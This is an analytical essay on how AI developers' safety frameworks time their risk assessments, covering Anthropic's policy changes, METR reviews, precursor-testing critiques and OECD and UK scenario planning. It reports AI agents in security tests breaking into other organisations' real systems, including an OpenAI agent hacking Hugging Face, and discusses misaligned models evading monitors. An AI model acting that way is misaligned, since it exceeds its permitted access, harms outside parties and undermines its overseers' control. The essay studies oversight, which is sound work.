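The change is harder to judge because Anthropic made it in two steps, dropping the fixed forward buffer in 2024 and the commitment to pause in 2026. The fullest outside analysis of the second step is *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance. They first reacted rather negatively to the new policy and became more positive as they studied it.

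Williams and Freund consider the commitment to pause the main loss. Under earlier versions of Anthropic's policy, the company was supposed to apply specified protections when a model had a dangerous capability, and to stop work if it lacked them. It can now report that the risk is unacceptably high and carry on, as long as it explains why. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause as much alarm as a pause, which would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have pushed governments and rivals to act.

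They also point out that Anthropic used to specify protections for two levels beyond current capabilities and now does so only for the next one. If a model skips a level, the company may have no plan for the level the model reaches. Anthropic also used to commit to security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, but now only recommends it for the whole industry. For a developer worried about jumps, losing this commitment is at least as serious as losing the pause, because strong security takes a long time to build.

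It is unclear how much protection the old commitments gave. An escape clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors went ahead without similar ones, and Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that the company would pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, expected complaints about the move away from "hard commitments" and wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

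Karnofsky argues that if admitting a model has crossed a threshold has severe consequences or stops the work, staff have a reason to find that it hasn't. It is easier to be frank in a report that carries no automatic penalty. Williams and Freund accept this, and they largely accept Anthropic's argument that a company which stops alone may hand the lead to less careful ones. They prefer an honest policy to promises that the company would break.

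They see the new reports as a real gain in openness, especially about internal models, because no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. The first two reports partly support this view. In August Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, and it downgraded its February verdict on its own safety (The Next Web reported both). A forecast of capabilities would not have revealed a failure like that. Repeated assessments of the current situation can correct mistakes about the safeguards as well as about the models.

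But Anthropic still largely assesses itself, as Williams and Freund complain. It sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Its policy requires outside review if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and omits information that matters to the assessment. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also demand a review of any report, though that review may stay private.

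Anthropic remains free to stop, and it keeps a narrower commitment to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In November 2026 it postponed its next leading model by six weeks to develop stronger protections against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could get longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). This is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never hold a model back without a binding promise. But it is only one fairly short delay, and the decision rested with the company's leaders.

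On balance, the change made Anthropic's reports more informative about the present but left fewer decisions settled in advance. That is worthwhile if progress is slow enough for people to read a report, debate it and act, but a response agreed beforehand is much more valuable if capabilities jump too quickly for that.

### How other frameworks look ahead

Google DeepMind kept a buffer to allow for progress between rounds of tests. The first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, in May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The 2025 versions omit these figures and rely on an "alert threshold", a test score chosen to warn that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round. DeepMind can test more often or lower the threshold if progress speeds up and the buffer no longer looks adequate.

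DeepMind used this system in 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but had not reached the dangerous level. It thought a revised model might reach that level within a few months, and it brought its safeguards forward. The buffer worked in this case because the next step was small. The system relies on models passing through the gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level rather than jumping over it. Shah and colleagues make the same assumption for DeepMind's wider safety plan.

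OpenAI relies mainly on testing before release. In the 2023 draft of its *Preparedness Framework*, it planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. The April 2025 version instead covers each new leading model the company plans to release, agents that substantially extend what its systems can do, and major changes in how people can use an existing model. It also covers small updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. This provision allows for jumps, but it applies only after someone notices the unexpected capability.

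OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" level, and during development too for one that reaches "Critical". Axios reported that in August 2026 the company was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Like Anthropic's default in 2024, this addresses uncertainty about a model that already exists.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) is the only one of these texts that calls for dated forecasts of capability from developers. The Code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers divide each severe risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability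 distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

The Code also requires developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that work less well than expected. Developers also choose trigger points for lighter tests between full assessments. They can define these points by time, computing power, stage of development or the access that users get.

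Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Framework | What triggers an assessment | Longest regular interval | How far it looks ahead | Provision for a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute | 3 months | Sixfold growth in effective compute | Buffer, and a pause if safeguards fall behind |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, judged by tests | 6 months of accumulated improvements | Informal estimates only | Some headroom, but sets "surprising advances" aside |
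| Anthropic, July 2026 | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal one is riskier | 6 months | Plans, with no forecast required | Separate analysis at release, or within 30 days of the finding |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Regular tests, with closer study after an alert | No fixed figure | To the next round of tests | Buffer that DeepMind can widen |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New leading model, major agent or major change in use | No fixed figure | No fixed period | New assessment if an update is unexpectedly capable |
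| EU Code, July 2025 | Release, plus trigger points that the developer chooses | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Estimated date of passing the next risk tier | Safety margin that allows for later gains |

The Code addresses the complaint that forecasts are poor by calling for developers to show how uncertain their forecasts are. If a company expects to pass the next tier "between four months and three years from now", its forecast is vague, but regulators can still learn that a six-month interval between assessments might be too long. They can also compare the expected date with how long the next safeguards will take to build. However, developers choose their own tiers and margin, and they can satisfy the Code's wording with a forecast that leaves out sudden jumps in capability.

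Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, so each should have given the EU's AI Office estimates of when its models will pass the next tier. The Code does not require the companies to publish those estimates in full.

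## The case that these windows leave out the most dangerous scenarios

Most of these schedules assume that a model will first show a mild form of a dangerous ability, a test will detect it, and the developer will strengthen its safeguards before a later model reaches the dangerous level. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, argued that developers have no good grounds for counting on this order.

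### What a clean test result can promise

Barnett and Thiergart start by noting that a model that breaks into a practice system clearly has that ability, but if it fails, the evaluators may have used it badly. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the examples of a common kind of memory flaw in software. Google security researchers working on Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better way of working. Without any new training, it exploited 71% on the first attempt, a fourteenfold increase, and all of them when it could try several times.

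Tests therefore give a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. In June, before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR could not set an upper bound on its abilities. METR also saw it misread subtle instructions and make poor research choices, and concluded that the results fitted a roughly "on-trend" advance. That judgement was reasonable, but assessors rely more on the trend once a model has outgrown the tests, and the trend will mislead them if capability has jumped. Anthropic had a similar problem by August because its best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, according to the online commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

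Models that don't exist yet are even harder to assess. Developers test for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If they find none, they treat some further amount of scaling as safe. Barnett and Thiergart describe each clean result as giving assurance about a limited stretch of further development, with confidence falling towards the end of it. The assurance is continuous only if developers run the next test before that stretch ends.

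Their condition is easy to write down. Let G be the gap in months between the precursor and the dangerous ability, I the interval between tests, and R the time the developer needs to strengthen its safeguards. In the worst case the precursor appears just after a test, and the developer learns of it I months later. The safeguards are ready in time only if

G ≥ I + R

If a developer tests every six months and needs three months to build safeguards, the precursor has to appear at least nine months before the dangerous ability. If it appears only five months before, the dangerous ability can arrive before any test has detected the precursor, though more frequent tests would help. If both abilities appear at the same time, they turn up in the same test, and no testing schedule can give the developer three months to build safeguards.

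Barnett and Thiergart argue that the gap between a precursor ability and the dangerous one might be zero, because a third factor could produce both. Suppose a model can't find flaws in small programs or break into large networks because it loses track of long tasks. Fixing that one weakness might give it both skills at once. They also think a fundamental breakthrough could bypass the expected sequence, and that even a modest improvement in elicitation could raise the precursor and the dangerous ability together.

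Tying tests to inputs can still leave developers too little time to prepare. If progress ran at three times its normal pace, the 1.5-fold margin that Anthropic's 2023 policy left at the next test would last about three weeks. The test would come on time, but few safeguards can be built that quickly.

Barnett and Thiergart call the assumptions behind precursor testing "unjustifiable". They show that a clean test can't guarantee that a precursor will appear before the dangerous ability, but they don't show how often dangerous abilities arrive without one, and they give no count of such cases. They also think elicitation may get easier as developers train models specifically to act as agents, which would make another fourteenfold surprise less likely, though they call this prediction very uncertain. An assessor who claims only that the risk is low can accept an assumption that usually holds,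 if the exceptions are rare enough given the harm they would do.

### What developers have promised

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, looked at whether developers have prepared for such exceptions. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

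The scores for analysing and evaluating risk matter most for assessment windows, and even that imaginary company would get only 39% on them, compared with 75% for governance. A developer can copy a good audit committee from a rival, but no rival has an equally good method for setting a risk limit and checking whether it has been reached. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks they had not already listed, which is a serious gap if a sudden jump might give a model an unfamiliar ability.

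Because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly, Stelling and colleagues want thresholds to include safety margins and developers to specify safeguards beforehand. The companies tend instead to promise to develop safeguards later, which makes R longer, so the developer needs an earlier warning.

A testing schedule that speeds up only after someone notices a jump in capability has a related weakness. If staff found the jump by testing the model, a rule telling them to test it adds little. Otherwise, they will notice the jump only if the new ability shows up in ordinary use, and an ability to design pathogens probably wouldn't. A developer that uses triggers based on surprise or computing power should therefore keep a calendar limit as well, because it works even if nobody notices the jump.

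The SaferAI scores have limits too. Stelling and colleagues assessed only written commitments, and they checked whether each commitment was present without judging its quality. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. A company may also do far more testing than outsiders could infer from its framework. For example, when METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in late summer 2026, Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence that outsiders can't predict how a company would respond to a jump in capability than evidence that it would respond badly.

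### How a small chance adds up

Short windows cause trouble even if every report is accurate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of a dangerous jump is 2% in any six months. An assessor could fairly call that small and write about the other 98%. Five years contain ten such windows, and the chance of at least one jump in that time is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Ten assessors in a row could each have good reason to leave out a 2% chance, and readers would never see the combined chance of 18%. Over ten years, the combined chance is 33%.

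The chance of a jump also depends on the number of developers. If five companies each had an independent 2% chance of a jump in any six-month period, the chance of at least one jump would be almost 10% within six months and about 64% within five years. But the companies hire from one another and use similar methods, so their jumps would tend to happen around the same time. On these assumptions, a more realistic five-year figure would be between 18%, the chance for a single company, and 64%. A risk report from one company covers only the chance of a jump at that company.

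A good objection to this arithmetic is that it adds up the chance of a jump, not the chance of harm, and repeated assessment is supposed to catch a jump before it causes harm. If a new ability takes a year to cause serious damage and the company finds it within six months, the chance of harm is much lower than 18%. But if the damage comes within weeks, the next scheduled report arrives too late to help. Short windows therefore do very little to reduce the danger from jumps that cause harm quickly.

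The 2% figure could also change. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently "even over a horizon of months", because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve themselves will suddenly produce something far more powerful. If Cotra is right, the jump term isn't small enough to ignore even for a single six-month window.

A developer could easily account for longer-term risk by publishing a rough five-year estimate beside its six-month one. The five-year estimate would be poor, but readers could see whether the company thought the long-run chance was closer to 2% or 20%.

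### Whether six months is still a short interval

Even without a sudden jump, faster progress weakens a fixed assessment schedule because capabilities grow more between assessments. METR's task time horizon used to double about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about 3.2-fold in six months, compared with 1.8-fold before. To keep growth between assessments to 1.8-fold, a developer would have to reassess about every 3.1 months instead of every six.

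The table adds a column for seven months, roughly the age of the oldest description a reader might have to rely on under Anthropic's rules. The last row is hypothetical.

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 7 months | Interval that limits growth to 1.8-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 2.0-fold | 6 months |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 3.8-fold | 3.1 months |
| 2 months | 8-fold | 11-fold | 1.7 months |

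The doubling time seems reliable enough for this purpose. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the 3.6-month figure would shift the 3.1-month interval by about ten days.

The horizons themselves are much less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is more than four months of progress at the current pace. A developer may therefore know quite accurately how fast its safety buffer is shrinking and still misjudge how much is left by several months.

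A task time horizon doesn't measure danger. The ability to help with a biological weapon might grow faster or slower than the ability to finish long software tasks, and a 3.2-fold increase could be harmless for a model that starts far below the danger level. But developers who kept a six-month limit while progress sped up have accepted more change between assessments, whether or not they meant to. They could avoid this by setting the limit in doublings instead of months. At the earlier pace, six months allowed about 0.86 of a doubling. Even then the schedule would lag, since it takes several new models to establish that the doubling time has shortened.

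### A low rating that depends on limited capability

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Their best guess was also that the risk had been low in July. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training, which is meant to give models good aims. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

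The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Examples left out of the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

The reason for a low risk rating matters. Catastrophe requires a model to have harmful aims, be able to act on them, and get past the safeguards. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chances of these are 10%, 1% and 50%. Multiplying them gives an overall risk of 0.05%, which is low mainly because the model's capability is limited. If a jump in capability raised the second figure to 50%, the risk would be 2.5%, fifty times higher, without any change in the model's aims or the safeguards. In practice the third figure would probably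 rise too, because a more capable model should be better at evading controls.

Anthropic's argument has the same weak point. The company first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, based partly on its experience with earlier models. That experience would be a poor guide after a jump in capability. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

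It is reasonable to call a weak model safe because it is weak. Abilities are easier to test than aims, and in July this may well have been the best argument available. But a rating based on weakness stops being valid when capability grows, whatever the date on the report. The METR review appeared 14 weeks after the coverage date, and in that time a measure that doubles every 3.6 months would have risen about 1.8-fold.

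METR had given a similar split verdict in the spring on a different risk. Reviewing Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It was persuaded by evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Such evidence isn't available to assessors before a release. METR also found that Anthropic had focused on a single large step, full automation, and overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before then.

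### Testing before release

Developers have a strong reply to much of this. They test new models before release, so if a jump shows up, they can add safeguards or withhold the model before it harms anyone. Barnett and Thiergart largely accept this for misuse, provided that evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities and nobody steals the model. OpenAI, for example, paused parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests, according to the newsletter X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026).

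Testing before release gives less protection against a misaligned model, because the danger can start during training, when staff first use the model for their own work, or even during the tests. X-Risk Daily reported in August 2026 that an OpenAI agent under testing had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, in July and taken OpenAI by surprise.

Anthropic had similar trouble. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards added for release. Anthropic missed one case, from January, in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts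 and found it only after identifying further transcripts in August, so the incident went unnoticed for longer than a six-month reassessment interval.

The mistake in Anthropic's case was in the test set-up, and nothing suggests that a sudden jump caused it. But a more capable model that made the same unplanned connection could do much more damage, and could do it before anyone had decided whether to release the model. The reply also doesn't apply to abilities that outsiders discover in a model already on sale, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

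If the tests are good, testing before release mostly answers the objection that these windows leave out the most dangerous scenarios involving new public models and human attackers. The objection still applies to internal use and to better ways of using old models.

### Reports between the regular ones

Anthropic's defenders can also point out that six months is only a maximum. METR published its assessments of Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 on 9 June and 1 September 2026, twelve weeks apart, which is within the 3.1-month limit implied by the faster doubling time. Other warnings have come outside the reporting schedule. In early November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it might "imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress, as Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *AI #193*. Within days, the company said it had met the definition, based on what it expected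 from future models.

These extra assessments are quicker but less thorough. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, and on what it knew of earlier models and trends. It ran only a few tests itself, and it assessed the model's ability to do AI research, not every severe risk. An assessment like that should catch a very large jump in general ability but could easily miss a jump in a single dangerous skill.

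Assessors can also examine a whole company over a set period instead of one model at its launch, which brings in agents that the public never sees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with an assessment window of 16 February to 16 March. It came out in May. Two months is a respectable lag for a study of four companies, but at the current doubling time, capability grows by about half in that period.

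Off-cycle work therefore weakens the complaint that public models are assessed too rarely. It weakens the same complaint about internal models much less, because the 30-day period starts with the company's own finding.

### Abilities that nobody can specify

A more basic reply is that critics are asking for the impossible. Anyone can imagine a jump to almost any ability, and an assessor who had to rule out every such jump could never call a model safe. Nobody could check a report full of invented abilities either, whereas others can test a claim about an existing model and show if it is wrong.

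It would be unfair to blame Anthropic for failing to predict an ability that nobody had thought of, but assessors can say when their conclusion stops applying without specifying the new ability. Anthropic did something like this in its 2025 pilot report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that its assessment also held for future models within a specified scope. Assessors could likewise state that a rating lapses if any model beats the covered ones by more than a stated margin on a named set of tests, or if someone finds a technique that improves an existing model by as much. Readers would then know that a jump had voided the rating, even if nobody had foreseen that kind of jump.

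Some precautions also work without a forecast. Barnett and Thiergart recommend much stronger security against both thieves and the models themselves, and independent auditors with the same access as the developer's staff. They also want red lines well below the level that evaluators think dangerous. If a model crosses one, the developer would be committed to halting development until it can make a more principled case for safety. This would sometimes stop harmless models, and lower red lines would cause more false alarms. A developer that believes jumps are very rare will find that drawback too great, but one that puts the chance of a jump at 18% over five years should probably accept it.

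### A record that could settle the dispute

People on both sides could learn more from a public log of unexpected capability gains than from further argument. For each gain, the log would need to record when a model first had the ability, when a test first revealed it, when staff and then the public began using the model, and when adequate safeguards were ready. It should also note whether a precursor test had given a warning. Developers could recover the first of these dates by keeping old models and retesting them with new techniques.

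If Barnett and Thiergart are right, the log will contain cases in which the precursor and the dangerous ability appeared together, and retests will keep revealing serious abilities in models that had passed. If Google DeepMind and Anthropic are right to rely on tests and buffers, warnings will have come before the dangerous abilities, early enough to act on.

The few entries available so far are mixed. DeepMind's alert for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 was a clear success, and OpenAI's pause on Astra at least came before release. The early tests of GPT-4 Turbo were a miss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) may have given a late warning. It was published in November, nearly four months after the 15 July coverage date of the August report it reviews. METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible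 that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Successes are also more likely to become public than failures, because a company that misses a jump may not know it has anything to report.

Large jumps are too rare to provide enough data on their own. An observer would need to see developers catch about 30 in a row to be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten. If each company had a 2% chance of a large jump every six months, five companies would take around 150 years to produce 30. The log would have to rely on smaller surprises, such as a score on a dangerous skill that exceeds the developer's written forecast by more than its stated margin. Those happen often enough to show whether the alarms work, though a company that catches every small surprise might still miss a big one.

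Secrecy is the other obstacle. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Developers could probably publish a list of dates and forecast errors without losing their lead, because it would reveal much less than a description of training methods.

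## The case for scenarios without probabilities

Some public bodies describe several possible futures for AI up to a fixed date, decline to say how likely each one is, and test policies against all of them. They neither rate today's models nor predict how fast AI will improve. A well-chosen set of futures lets a government prepare for a sudden jump in capability without having to forecast one.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sets out four possible paths for AI. The UK Government Office for Science followed in June with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which describes five futures.

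### Why leave the probabilities out

The Government Office for Science distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty. A casino faces risk, because it knows every number on the roulette wheel and the odds of each. Under deep uncertainty, people don't know the odds and may not know all the possible outcomes. The Office argues that more data and calculation cannot resolve deep uncertainty, so it leaves out estimates of likelihood. Hobbs and colleagues also assign no probabilities. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions and thought "unknown unknowns" added to the uncertainty.

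There is also a technical reason to omit probabilities. They add up to 100% only if the outcomes don't overlap and cover every possibility, and neither set of scenarios meets both conditions. The OECD paths do not cover every plausible future, and the British authors expect the real one to mix elements of all five scenarios. Detailed scenarios are also very unlikely to come true exactly. If a scenario contained ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, all ten would be right only 11% of the time. That figure would be a poor guide to whether the general kind of future deserved attention.

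Probabilities might also narrow people's attention. When asked what they expected by 2030, the OECD's experts described something between its two middle scenarios. If the scenarios had percentages attached, a busy department might plan for those two and neglect the less likely ones, much as an assessor does by considering only smooth progress.

Officials can instead look for policies that work tolerably well in every scenario. For example, a government could spend £1 billion on a team that tests models and responds quickly to AI incidents. The team saves nothing if AI progress slows, £3 billion if it continues and £25 billion if it takes off (all figures are invented). Even if officials ignore the middle case, the team is worth its cost on average once the chance of a take-off exceeds 4%, so they don't need to settle whether that chance is 10% or 40%. If the team cost £10 billion, the threshold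 would be 40%, and they would need to settle that question.

Scenarios without probabilities are therefore good enough for cheap precautions but much less helpful for expensive ones. They also can't be used to calculate a total risk, because they don't include the chance of each kind of future. But leaving out probabilities does avoid implicitly setting the chance of a jump to zero, as long as at least one scenario includes a jump.

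But authors still judge likelihood when they choose which futures to describe. Both sets include only "plausible" futures, which amounts to a probability threshold without a number. A very unlikely catastrophe can fall below that threshold, and readers can't tell how unlikely the authors thought it was. The British authors could also have given rough odds for their three rates of progress (a slowdown, a continuation and a take-off), which overlap much less than the full scenarios do.

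### Four paths from the OECD

Hobbs and colleagues used evidence available up to October 2025. They reviewed research, interviewed nine experts and revised the scenarios after comments from an OECD expert group.

In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 are much like those of 2025, though companies have made them easier to use. In "Progress Slows", AI is a useful assistant that handles well-defined tasks lasting hours or days, and people still check its important decisions. In "Progress Continues", it carries out month-long digital projects with little supervision but still struggles to learn on the job and handle messy real-world situations. In "Progress Accelerates", AI matches or surpasses people at most or all mental work and can revise its own broad goals.

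The authors scored each path on nine OECD indicators of ability, such as language, creativity and physical manipulation. The scale runs from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every indicator. In "Progress Accelerates", AI reaches 5 on seven indicators and 4 on the two that concern robots.

The authors treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence as variants of this fastest path and call both speculative. The AGI variant differs from the main version only in that its robots also reach human level. The main version would already count as AGI under the British definition, which is human-level performance across most cognitive tasks, so a reader who sets aside the AGI variant as too speculative is still left with AGI in the main version.

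In the superintelligence variant, AI exceeds human level on the seven non-robotic indicators. The paper gives this variant two paragraphs and a row of scores, while each main path gets a long description and arguments for and against its plausibility. That is reasonable in a paper about capabilities, but it means the scenario with perhaps the most severe risks is one of the least developed.

Six other variants change the mix of abilities. In "Forgetful AI", for example, progress continues but memory lags. "AI as a Narrow Tool" comes closest to a gain in a single dangerous skill, because coding and mathematics improve while most other abilities stall. The authors don't explore what an attacker might do with such a system.

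Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of these paths or variants. Some of their experts thought even superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people within decades.

### The curves behind the four paths

To make the paths more concrete, the authors extrapolated METR's task time horizon and similar measures for six other kinds of task. For software, they started from a horizon of 137 minutes at 50% reliability and a doubling time of seven months. Each path also has a historical comparison.

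| OECD path | Assumption about doubling | Software task length by mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then a plateau | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress Continues | Every doubling takes 7 months | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
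| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than 1 month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

The days and months in this table include all 24 hours of each day. The authors define a month as 43,830 minutes, the length of a calendar month, but METR measures working time. At 40 hours a week, 24 of these days equal about 14 weeks of work, and a month equals about 18. Anyone who reads "a month" as an ordinary working month will underestimate the faster paths by a factor of about four.

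The fastest path follows a simple formula. Let d be the starting doubling time in months and r the fraction by which each doubling shortens. If the first doubling is already shorter than d, the time needed for n doublings is

T(n) = d(1 − r) × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r

With d = 7 and r = 0.1, about 21 doublings fit into the 56 months from October 2025 to mid-2030, compared with eight if the doubling time stays at seven months.

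Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and test other values. If each doubling took 30% less time than the last, AI would reach the level of the fastest scenario in 2027 instead of 2030. If each took 3% less time, AI would reach it in 2034, and with no acceleration, in 2037. They add that shortages of energy and other inputs could slow progress after 2030, which makes the later dates less certain.

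The result therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody can yet measure well. Changing it from 10% to 3% moves the most dangerous of the four main paths from the end of the window to four years after it. This supports the decision to describe several futures, because a single forecast from the same formula would have given false confidence.

The authors stop extrapolating at tasks of one month because they think the measure is not very informative about ability beyond that point. This is sensible, especially as the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into 63 months. But the cut-off makes the two faster paths look more alike than they are. One is listed as "24 days" and the other as "more than 1 month", but the first reflects eight doublings and the second 21, which is a difference of a factor of several thousand.

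All four paths are smooth curves. The description of the fastest one includes "novel breakthroughs", but the curve spreads their effect over years. The authors also say that progress could be rapid until 2027 and then level off, but they don't develop that case. None of the paths includes a jump in capability within a few weeks.

The fastest path contains no sudden leap, but this hardly matters late in the path. The formula gives almost six doublings in the last six months before mid-2030, a nearly 60-fold gain that would look like a jump to anyone testing twice a year. The lack of a leap matters much more early on. The path's first doubling takes 6.3 months instead of seven, a difference too small to serve as a warning, and the path would not reach METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months until 2028.

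After a jump, AI progress could also fall within the OECD's range for 2030 despite having been far outside it earlier. Suppose a new technique adds two years' worth of progress, or 3.4 doublings, early in 2027, and the seven-month pace then resumes. By mid-2030 AI has gone through 11.4 doublings, between the totals for "Progress Continues" and "Progress Accelerates". But in mid-2027 it has gone through 6.3, compared with 2.9 and 3.6 on those two paths. A government that had planned for both endpoints could still be years behind in 2027.

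### How the International AI Safety Report uses the paths

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) brought the OECD paths to a wider audience. More than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, guided this review of the science. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes in the foreword that it draws on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to offer "more specific scenarios and forecasts". According to a summary by the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the report presents all four paths as plausible.

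The executive summary covers the four paths in one sentence, which says that by 2030 progress could slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for example if AI speeds up its own development. Ministers who read only the summary still learn that experts take both a plateau and a dramatic acceleration seriously.

Bengio and colleagues discuss capabilities by 2030 in the background chapter. They organise the risk chapter by type of harm, with eight sections on subjects such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the labour market, and none is devoted to a particular path of progress. A policymaker who wants to know how dangerous the world would be if progress accelerated has to piece the answer together from all eight sections, then do the same for a plateau.

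This arrangement suits a review of evidence, because researchers study risks such as cyberattacks or loss of control, not scenarios such as "Progress Slows". It is less suited to the "evidence dilemma" that the writers set out to ease. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed. To choose between acting and waiting, a government needs to know how the harm differs between scenarios.

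The OECD paper and the Safety Report also drew on many of the same people. The OECD interviewed nine experts, including Bengio and six other people who are senior advisers to the Safety Report. Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD paper, later advised on the British scenarios, which also cite the Safety Report and METR's data. If the three publications agree that a future is plausible, that is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups, and all three could have overlooked the same thing.

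### Five futures from the British government

The British scenarios cover more than capability. The Government Office for Science worked with the science ministry and the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, to choose six "critical uncertainties", or very important factors that are hard to predict. It scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six.

| Scenario | Capability | Access to models | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
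|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

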